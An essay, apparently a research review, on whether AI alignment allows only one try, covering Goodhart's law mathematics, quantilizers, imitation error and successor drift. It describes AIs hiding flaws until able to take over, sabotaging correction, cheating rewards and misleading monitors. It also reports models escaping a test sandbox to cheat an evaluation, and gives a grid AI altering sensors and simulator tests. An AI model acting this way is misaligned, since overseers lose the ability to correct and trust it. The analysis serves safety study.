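Much of the debate goes back to *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Christiano replied that researchers would learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith thought that people might catch AIs trying to take over and learn from the attempt.

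Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research questioned whether a new setting has to differ in any way that matters. He wrote that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that the move from weak to powerful AI might be similar. The comparison shows that a change of setting is not dangerous in itself. But an AI, unlike the machine in his example, might behave differently because it knew that its situation had changed and that it could now win.

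Barak makes the fullest case for learning from mistakes along the way. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, that people use for longer and more important work. He compares this to moving from intern to manager to mayor, with many different models in these jobs. Barak thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide their true aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects visible failures of growing size, though he admits that people might explain them away and so miss many chances to correct the problem.

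Others replied that people would see only the failures the AIs could not hide. An AI with secret aims would do better to wait until it was strong enough to succeed, and developers who kept removing the misbehaviour they could see might mistake its decline for progress. One commenter noted that an AI with perhaps a 10% chance of taking over might still try if it expected a more powerful AI to replace it soon. Frequently replacing or retraining models might therefore provoke some early attempts, which would be dangerous but would also give people a warning.

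An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a new AI has a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of having flaws that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance of having flaws that it hides. If it passes every test, the chance that it is safe rises to 60/70, or about 86%, but the chance that it is hiding flaws also rises, from 10% to about 14%. If it then passes a new test that catches half of the AIs that hide their flaws, the chance that it is safe rises to about 92%. The tests are very useful, but as the AI passes more of them, more of the remaining risk comes from flaws that they can't find.

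After *Irretrievability* appeared, readers argued about whether these critics had understood Yudkowsky. Habryka collected statements by Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Shlegeris and wrote that all four misrepresented the main point, though he later softened this criticism, especially of Shlegeris. According to Yudkowsky's defenders, he had asked whether people would learn enough before the critical try, and the critics had answered as if he thought people would learn nothing. *AGI Ruin* had already accepted that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems.

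Greenblatt found the critics' statements reasonable. He thought the real disagreement was about how much of the learning would carry over, and that the essay gave no way to settle it. Marks agreed, and restated in the comments that he expects some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability but thinks work with weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. That work includes alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting the weaker AIs to do useful safety research. He complained that Yudkowsky seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting such work to help. Another commenter checked the original text and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated mildly and the other three had not misrepresented it.

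Marks and Greenblatt are right that the essay doesn't measure how much carries over. Yudkowsky chose Viking 1, Mars Observer and the fall of France because they are failures that support his point, so we can't use them to estimate how often a single try fails. A former aerospace engineer offered better evidence in the comments, about small, cheap satellites called cubesats. Until about 2009, roughly half of those that reached space never made contact or went silent within days. The figure later fell to around 20%, which the engineer credits mainly to companies that launched many copies of one design and to parts that had already flown. Earlier launches therefore helped a lot when later satellites closely resembled them. The two sides disagree about whether AIs before and after the point of no return would be as similar.

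Kokotajlo suggested two ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by testing AIs in very realistic conditions, if they can keep the AIs from noticing the test. They can also make it less critical by monitoring the AIs closely and paying them to cooperate, so that one mistake does less damage. He is especially hopeful about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because it might reveal a problem while people could still fix it. Another commenter doubted that a company would stop after finding such a problem, because its rivals would keep going.

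### Whether correction can keep up with AI's influence

Some critics deny that there will be a point of no return, at least of the kind Yudkowsky describes. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks misaligned AIs will instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, and that people may well benefit overall. One of Barak's main claims in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

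Yudkowsky replies that if nobody knows how to align any of the AIs, they might agree among themselves to leave people out. Barak accepts that AI could do unlimited damage if it were running most of the world's infrastructure and every system turned malicious at once, but he doubts that the systems would act together. So a world with many AIs removes the point of no return only as long as enough of them would defend people.

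Grace argues that whether people get only a single try depends on speed. If an AI takes over abruptly, people are stuck with its errors. But it might instead become a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify it, change what it does and build new AIs. What matters then is how fast people can correct the errors compared with how fast AI's influence grows. Grace accepts that AI may eventually control most decisions, so she does not reject the first premise outright, but she thinks the errors could be smaller by then than they were at the start.

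A simple model shows why the two speeds matter. Suppose AI makes 1% of the world's important decisions today, its share doubles every *d* years, and people can no longer correct it once its share reaches 50%. Until then, they halve the remaining error in its goals every *c* years. The fraction of the error left when correction stops is

50^(−*d*/*c*).

| AI's share doubles every | People halve the error every | Time until correction stops | Error left |
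|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6 months | 5 years 8 months | 0.04% |
| Year | 2 years | 5 years 8 months | 14% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 17 months | 14% |
| 3 months | 2 years | 17 months | 61% |

Only the ratio of the two speeds affects the result, which is why the middle rows end with the same error. Slower growth helps only if people use the extra time to make corrections. The model also assumes they can see the error and the AI lets them fix it. If an AI hid part of the error, that part would not shrink.

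A commenter on *Irretrievability* used a similar comparison to explain Yudkowsky's historical examples. Viking 1 failed because its engineers lost their only way to correct it. Mars Observer failed because nobody could see the leak. France expected the German army to advance more slowly and its own army to respond more quickly than they did. A superintelligence could cause all three problems at once by acting faster than people could respond, hiding what it was doing and interfering with attempts to correct it.

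Grace still worried that AI would gain power so quickly that its errors became permanent. But she thought that by then it might already be aligned well enough to create what people would recognise as "a wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable. That would be a success if the goal is good lives, but it could still be an enormous loss compared with a near-best future. One commenter worried that AI would improve the world in this way while humanity missed what might be its last good chance to correct the remaining errors. Another pointed out that an AI that deceived its developers might also sabotage their attempts to change it.

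### Whether the point of no return could come before release

Von Wendt wrote that nobody can undo the creation of an unstoppable AI. Developers could create one and lose control of it before the public used it. An AI may cross the line between Before and After while it is still inside the company that built it, because the line depends on what the AI can do. Kokotajlo's main example of a critical moment is when an AI runs its developer's whole research programme. Greenblatt adds that the first critical try could be the decision to hand safety research over to AIs, the moment when AIs could first take over if they all conspired, or the later point when those AIs build a superintelligence.

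Anthropic and OpenAI both have models that are much stronger than the ones they sell. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees doubted whether the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their main worries were that models learn to cheat for rewards during training, and that some of the most advanced ones write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

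IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some of Axios's more than two dozen sources described tests in which the models were difficult or even impossible to control. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A company would have little reason to postpone training if it thought the danger began only at release.

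OpenAI has already lost control of models during testing, at least briefly. It acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the incident "a warning shot".

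People discovered the attack and could still change or switch off the models, so it was not a point of no return. It was the kind of visible, limited failure that Barak expects, and developers could learn from it. But the models reached the outside world without anyone releasing them, so keeping a model internal protects people only if the company can contain it.

Keeping a model internal means that fewer people can misuse it and developers have more time to study it. But it could also weaken the argument that developers can learn from mistakes as they go, because users and outside researchers can't notice failures in a model they never see. An internal model might also have more chances to cause lasting harm than a public one if it writes the company's code, runs its experiments or helps train the next model. To preserve its ability to correct mistakes, a company would have to restrict that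 work as well as delay the release.

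## What mathematics says about optimising a nearly right goal

If people can't correct a superintelligence, they have to live with whatever goal it has. Several researchers have tried to work out how much value people would lose if that goal were nearly right. The simplest result is that if the AI's error is small in every situation, the loss is small too, however powerful the AI is.

As before, U is the value people give a plan and V is the value the AI gives it, both now averaged over the plan's steps. The AI follows *a*, the best plan by V, while people would have chosen *b*, the best by U. If V never differs from U by more than *e*, three inequalities limit the regret:

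- U(*b*) ≤ V(*b*) + *e*, because the AI underrates *b* by at most *e*.
- V(*b*) ≤ V(*a*), because *a* has the highest score.
- V(*a*) ≤ U(*a*) + *e*, because the AI overrates *a* by at most *e*.

Together they give U(*b*) − U(*a*) ≤ 2*e*. The AI loses at most 2*e* per step, but the total loss can become large over many steps.

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, and an AI's valuation of each possible future is off by at most 0.05. The future it chose would then be worth at most 0.1 less than the best. People would get what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a near-best future, so this AI would meet the most demanding standard of harmlessness. Greater intelligence would not weaken this guarantee, because the proof already assumes that the AI finds the best plan by its own standard.

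### Accurate only in familiar situations

The guarantee holds only if the error is small in every situation the AI could bring about, including ones nobody has seen. The two AIs that divided resources between happiness and variety show how much this matters. The one that multiplied the two goods, with slightly wrong weights, never misjudged the value of a split by more than about 0.035. It could therefore lose at most 0.07, and it actually lost 0.0025.

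The AI that added the two goods was off by at most about 0.02 when each good got between 40% and 60% of the resources, but by 0.55 when all the resources went to happiness. Developers who tested both AIs only on fairly even splits would have thought both had learned people's values well.

Training gives developers the same limited kind of assurance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true one in the situations a base policy visits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy might be an AI's behaviour before further training. Under this definition, the correlation may not hold when a new policy takes the AI into other situations. People would want a superintelligence largely because it could do things nobody has done before, so it would probably encounter situations in which developers had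 not checked its goal.

### When a high score is probably a mistake

An error in the goal that is small on average can still be very large for a few plans, and a strong optimiser is good at finding those plans. Whether this ruins the result depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values.

Suppose an AI compares a vast number of plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the two have the same distribution, each accounts for half the score on average, so a plan with a score of *t* has an expected true value of *t*/2.

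The score is therefore twice the true value the AI should expect, even though its estimates are not biased overall. This is the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines the curse with Goodhart's law and concludes that optimising a proxy even weakly makes the AI more likely to miss its real target. But missing the target need not do any harm. If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better plan on average. A plan whose proxy score is beaten by only one plan in a million has an expected true value of about 3.4, compared with 4.75 for a plan equally rare in true value.

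The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. In the last column of the table, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| Score of the chosen plan | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
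|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, true value rises at first and then falls almost to zero, the average for all plans. One plan in a thousand has an error above 10, but fewer than one in three million has a true value above 5. So a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly a fairly ordinary one with a huge error.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. The heavy-tailed error in the table has a smaller standard deviation than the normal one, so its proxy correlates slightly better with true value (0.76 versus 0.71). A developer who compared the two proxies on a random sample of plans would probably choose the one that fails.

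*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results, assuming that the error is independent of true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually gains nothing on average. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, such selection increases expected true value without limit.

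"Catastrophic" here means that the result is no better than the average plan, which may not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. For a chatbot, the average plan might be an ordinary reply, so optimising would only waste effort. For a superintelligence, the average plan might produce the nearly worthless random arrangement of matter that Carlsmith describes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of a proxy stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They also estimate how selective someone can safely be when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.9, taking less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and taking only the top 1% requires a correlation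 of about 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would still be informative when picking one plan in tens of billions.

A superintelligence would probably be far more selective than that, and nobody knows what the tails of its errors would look like. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and later reward models might differ.

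### When errors depend on true value

Even with light tails, further optimisation can stop helping if a plan's error is related to its true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right about every plan worth more than 1 or less than −1. Its errors on the mediocre plans in between are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. As an AI optimises this proxy harder, the expected true value of its choice levels off at 1, although far better plans exist. Excellent plans are so rare that nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans with large errors.

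Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when true value and error are both normal but not independent. If their variances are *A* and *B* and their covariance is *C*, each extra point of score adds

(*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *B* + 2*C*)

to the expected true value. This gives one half in the earlier example, where *A* and *B* are 1 and *C* is 0. The fraction is always positive if true value varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more, but only if *C* is below −*A*, and then the proxy correlates negatively with true value from the start. In this purely normal world, a proxy that works in ordinary tests will also work at the extremes.

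Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the worst plans. Optimising the proxy then pushes true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what we would expect from the independent case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the loss has no limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. Only the shape of the error's tail varies with true value, and the tail is thickest for the worst plans.

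El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The simulated designers underestimate this effect tenfold, but their measure of user satisfaction still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true measure. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best scored 56,539 on the true measure. The version that did best on the designers' measure scored 986 on the true one, less than 2% as much.

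Independence is the assumption in these theorems that a superintelligence seems most likely to break. The AI could change the people who judge it, as the recommendation algorithm does, or look for plans that its overseers would misjudge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats errors that an adversary exploits as a separate form of Goodhart's law, and notes that they are especially hard to see while optimisation is weak. An adversary has reason to wait until the tests are over, and an adversary that arises inside the AI may appear only once the AI is powerful enough.

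### Leaving out something people want

A goal can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people want more of several things but can't have unlimited amounts of all of them. The AI's goal includes only some of them. If the AI reaches a final state, everything its goal omits will be at its minimum. If any of these were above its minimum, the AI could trade some of it for a little more of something in its goal.

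The harm from leaving something out of an AI's goal depends on how much people need it. Suppose people want three goods and have a budget of 3 units to divide among them, but the AI's goal omits the third good. An even split would give each good 1 unit, but the AI gives 1.5 units to each of the first two and nothing to the third.

If people value the result as the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, the best total is 3 and the AI's is 2√1.5, or about 2.45, a loss of about 18%. If they value it as the sum of the logarithms, the best total is 0, and the AI's total falls without limit as the amount of the third good approaches zero. Under both formulas, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. But with logarithms, no amount of the other two goods can make up for having none of the third.

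Whether people gain or lose also depends on where they start. If they had only half a unit of each good before the AI arrived, the AI would raise the sum of square roots from about 2.12 to 2.45, an improvement of about 15%. This AI would be benign, although it would fall short of the best outcome. With logarithms instead of square roots, the AI would ruin them from any starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any chosen amount under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or bad for people. This holds, for example, when the more people have of something, the less they value each extra unit relative to the resources it takes, until they hardly value it at all. Second, at least one thing left out of the goal must be able to fall low enough. The size of the loss then depends mainly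 on how far the omitted things can fall. If people can live well with none of something, leaving it out may do only limited damage.

The model also assumes that everything people want competes for the same resources. In reality, some of the things people want depend on others. An AI that cared about people's happiness but not about friendship might preserve friendship anyway, because most people need friends to be happy. But a superintelligence might find a way to make people happier without friends, and then happiness and friendship would compete. The assumption could therefore become more accurate as AI becomes more powerful.

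Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the AI's goal. Suppose the three goods stand at 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units. People could tell the AI to improve only the first and third goods and leave the second alone. It would split the 2 units evenly between them and reach the best outcome, even though its goal still left out the second good. With more goods, people could keep asking it to trade the good they need least for the one they need most.

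This works only if people can see which goods are running low and can change the goal before the AI depletes them too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore limit how fast the AI may change the world relative to how often people update its goal. When the goal omits some goods and does not protect them, they must also assume that the AI doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, it might destroy most of an omitted good for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. A superintelligence could exceed the limit on how fast it may change the world and could also prevent people from changing its goal.

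Feedback can also repair a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, perfectly optimising the repaired reward function gives results at least as good as a reference policy's. If the reference policy is how people already do things, this guarantees that they will be no worse off, but not that the future will be close to the best possible. The guarantee also holds only if people can still give feedback and the AI still uses it.

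### Whether any simpler goal is safe to optimise

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by giving an AI a goal that is simpler than human values but never conflicts with them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Improving the score on such a proxy would never lower the true reward.

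The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms together. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would rather clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than the kitchen alone, worth 3.

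Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One robot cleans the attic 20% of the time and never cleans the kitchen. Another cleans the attic 10% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first robot scores higher than the second on the proxy, 0.2 to 0.1, but its true score is lower, 0.2 to 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If an AI can choose any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score all policies equally. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies always exist if the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies, but a superintelligence would be valuable partly because it could invent policies that nobody had listed.

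This doesn't show that slightly wrong goals are disastrous, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, however small the difference in value and however unlikely the AI is to choose either. A proxy that is always within 0.01 of the true reward may be hackable, yet perfectly optimising it loses at most 0.02 per step. Skalse and colleagues noted that some people believe slight errors could be catastrophic because AIs would seek power, but that this had "yet to be rigorously established".

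In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since tried to establish something similar without relying on power-seeking. They consider an AI that knows its environment and perfectly optimises a fixed goal about outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if its value to people is below a safety threshold. The threshold is higher than the value people could expect if the AI perfectly optimised an unrelated goal, but no higher than the value they could expect if it acted without any knowledge of the world. Acting without knowledge is safer because an untrained robot falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

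Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs the software for a power grid and whose goal is to reduce outages and pass safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor detects danger, so the AI makes the sensors less sensitive. It then changes the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. People could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

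They prove that a safe goal has to contain at least

(1/*p*) · [*v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))]

bits of information about what people want. Here *v* is the safety threshold and *w* is the average value of optimising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. For any given outcome, an AI that tried to bring it about would have some average chance of succeeding, and *p* is the highest such chance.

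The answer depends heavily on these numbers. If *v* is 0.5, *w* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. This is far less data than developers use to train a large language model, though most of that data contains little information about human values. Marklund and colleagues think the amount of data actually needed is prohibitively large, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the AI would need descriptions of millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones turned out to be impossible.

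The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people hate one famine would then give an AI no information about whether they would hate another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still assume that the groups are independent. An AI that learned general human values from examples, as Grace expects, would break this assumption in a way that benefits people. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against listing good outcomes one by one than against learning from data. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI whose goal people keep updating, or one that judges its actions directly instead of by their outcomes.

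### Optimising less hard

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a little information about what people want can produce a goal that improves on uninformed behaviour, as long as the AI doesn't optimise it too hard. But the theorem shows only that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, and developers would still have to find it.

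In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a way to limit optimisation. It starts from a trusted baseline, such as the actions a careful person might take and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by the AI's proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1%, it acts as the baseline would in its best 1% of cases, as judged by the proxy.

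In the definition that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the baseline. The same limit therefore applies to the expected value of any cost that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost of the baseline.

If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% causes one at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is and however its errors are distributed. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. A maximiser with a bad proxy might pick the rotten one every time.

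Developers of language models often use a different kind of limit, which penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, because very rare outputs can earn enormous rewards.

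Suppose a model gives a worthless reply once in a trillion times, and its reward model mistakenly scores that reply at a million points. If the model starts giving the reply once in ten thousand times, its average reward rises by 100 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.002. The model would still behave normally 99.99% of the time, so this might be harmless in a chatbot, but it could be disastrous if the rare output were an attempt to seize power. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% could make the reply at most a hundred times more common, which is once in ten billion times.

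A quantilizer's safety depends on its baseline, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. People's past behaviour is an obvious candidate, but an action that is safe when a person takes it may be dangerous when a superintelligence does. A person might also, very occasionally, write a program that optimises something without limit. The guarantee only caps the probability of this at 1/*q* times its probability under the baseline. It also applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can grow over many decisions.

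The same cap applies to unlikely good outcomes. If a person following the baseline would find a cure for a disease once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would find it at most once in ten million. Developers could make *q* smaller to get more useful results, but in the disaster example they would lose the guarantee if *q* were as small as one in a million. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signals might be wrong, and leaves open how an agent could choose its own threshold.

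*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how hard an AI optimises would probably not be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it would make the AI worse at planning and acting in general. It also discusses training AIs to ignore consequences beyond a certain time, which gives them no incentive to scheme over the long term and need not make them worse at short tasks. But such AIs might be much less useful for projects that take years, which are some of the main things people would want from a superintelligence.

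## How errors add up over time and across generations of AI

Von Wendt expected a slight difference between an AI's goals and humanity's to add up over time. The total loss from almost any lasting error keeps rising, but it matters more whether the share of value lost rises too. If the total loss grows in proportion to time, people lose the same share of what they could have had, however long the AI runs. If it grows faster than that, an error that was harmless at first may eventually ruin almost everything.

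A fixed error in values produces the slower kind of growth, because the loss per step never exceeds twice the error. Suppose the error makes people lose 2% of the value of each year. They would lose the equivalent of 2 good years after a century and 200 after ten thousand years, but the share is 2% both times. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, this would still be a near-best future. The share rises only if the errors get larger or earlier errors cause later ones.

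### Copying good behaviour

When a system learns by copying an expert, its early errors can cause later ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the upper limit on the loss in this case grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. A small steering mistake takes it close to the edge of the road, where the careful driver never went. The program has no examples of how to get back, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it somewhere even less familiar.

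Suppose the program picks the wrong action in a fraction *e* of the situations the expert meets, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over *T* steps, it makes at most about *eT* mistakes while it is still on the expert's path, and each can lead to at most *T* bad steps. The expected loss is therefore at most *eT*².

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, a program that always recovered at once would spoil one step on average. The upper limit, *eT*², is 1,000 spoiled steps, which is all of them. The table includes a case in which the first mistake spoils that step and all later ones.

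| Steps | Spoiled steps if the program always recovers (*eT*) | Spoiled steps if it never recovers | Upper limit (*eT*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

If the program never recovers, the share of spoiled steps rises from about 0.5% to 90%, although its error rate on the expert's path never changes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a slightly milder case. Its formula fits a system that stays wrong after a mistake until another mistake happens to reverse it. An error rate of 0.001 then leads to about 284 mistakes over 1,000 steps.

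A superintelligence that learned its values from examples could drift in a similar way, because its decisions would create situations that the examples did not cover. But the driving program only copies behaviour and, unlike an AI that pursues a goal, has no aim to guide it back after an error. The *eT*² limit therefore applies better to an AI that imitates good behaviour than to one that understands what the behaviour is for.

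### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues' remedy is a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program drives, and the expert notes what he or she would have done in each situation the program gets into. The developers add these examples to the data, retrain the program and repeat the process, so the program learns what to do after its own mistakes. The limit on the expected loss falls to about

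*ueT*,

where *e* is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of one step, the limit is *eT*, or one spoiled step in 1,000. If recovery costs up to five steps, the limit is five.

If some mistakes can't be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is *eT*² again. This supports von Wendt's emphasis on irreversibility, since feedback can prevent errors from building up only if recovery is still possible. The method also requires an expert who knows what to do in the situations the program reaches. People might not be able to do this for a superintelligence doing things nobody had done before.

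Programs can sometimes avoid the quadratic loss without any feedback, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed. They analysed a common way of training that penalises the learner more heavily the less likely it thought the expert's actual choice was. The loss then grows only in proportion to *T* under three conditions:

- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
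- The learner is capable of copying the expert's rule exactly.
- The learner uses one rule throughout, instead of a separate rule for each step.

A longer demonstration then gives the learner more information about the same rule, so its error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the extra steps do not help in this way, and the quadratic loss remains. Quadratic loss can also be unavoidable if the expert sometimes acts at random, unless mistakes are fairly easy to recover from. When Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not lose a larger share of the reward on longer tasks.

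Errors can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is much faster than *T*². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen when actions can vary by any amount, such as the angle of a robot's joint, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. A robot imitating an expert will nearly always be slightly off, whereas a program that picks the next word from a list can often match the expert exactly.

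The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilize one make the other unstable, so an imitator that copies the corrections may make things worse. In a simulation of such a case, doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it eventually outperformed every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that the imitator could avoid this result by committing to several actions at a time or by learning from more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. But if disturbances grow on their own, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always prevent errors from growing exponentially. So how fast an imitator's errors add up depends on the world it acts in as well as on how small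 the errors are.

### A model of successive AIs

Errors could also grow as each AI builds the next. AI already does much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, although people still chose the research directions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also wrote that each version of Claude could eventually come from the one before it, "without human involvement", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

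A simple model describes how misalignment might change along such a chain. Let *x*(*t*) be the misalignment of generation *t*. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *w*.

Here *w* is the new error that each handover adds, and *a* is the factor that multiplies the inherited error. The inherited error shrinks at each handover if *a* is below 1, stays the same if *a* is exactly 1, and grows if *a* is above 1. In the table, the first AI is perfectly aligned and *w* is 0.01.

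| Generations | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 26 |

With *a* = 0.95, the error levels off near *w*/(1 − *a*), which is 0.2. With *a* = 1.05, the error is about 130 times that after 100 generations and still growing. Halving *w* would halve every number in the table, but the last column would still grow.

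The three cases are hard to tell apart after ten generations. Developers with only rough measures of misalignment might not know which case they were in until the error was large. The error would have less time to grow over fewer generations, but a large enough *a* could still cause great damage quickly. With *a* = 2, the error would reach about 10 after ten generations.

An AI that cared about its own goal and could copy it perfectly would have *a* = 1 and *w* = 0. The error would neither grow nor be corrected, so people would again face the constant yearly loss. Misalignment grows exponentially only if AIs magnify the errors they inherit, and it shrinks only if they help remove them. Optimists and pessimists about successors disagree mainly about which is more likely.

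### The basin of attraction

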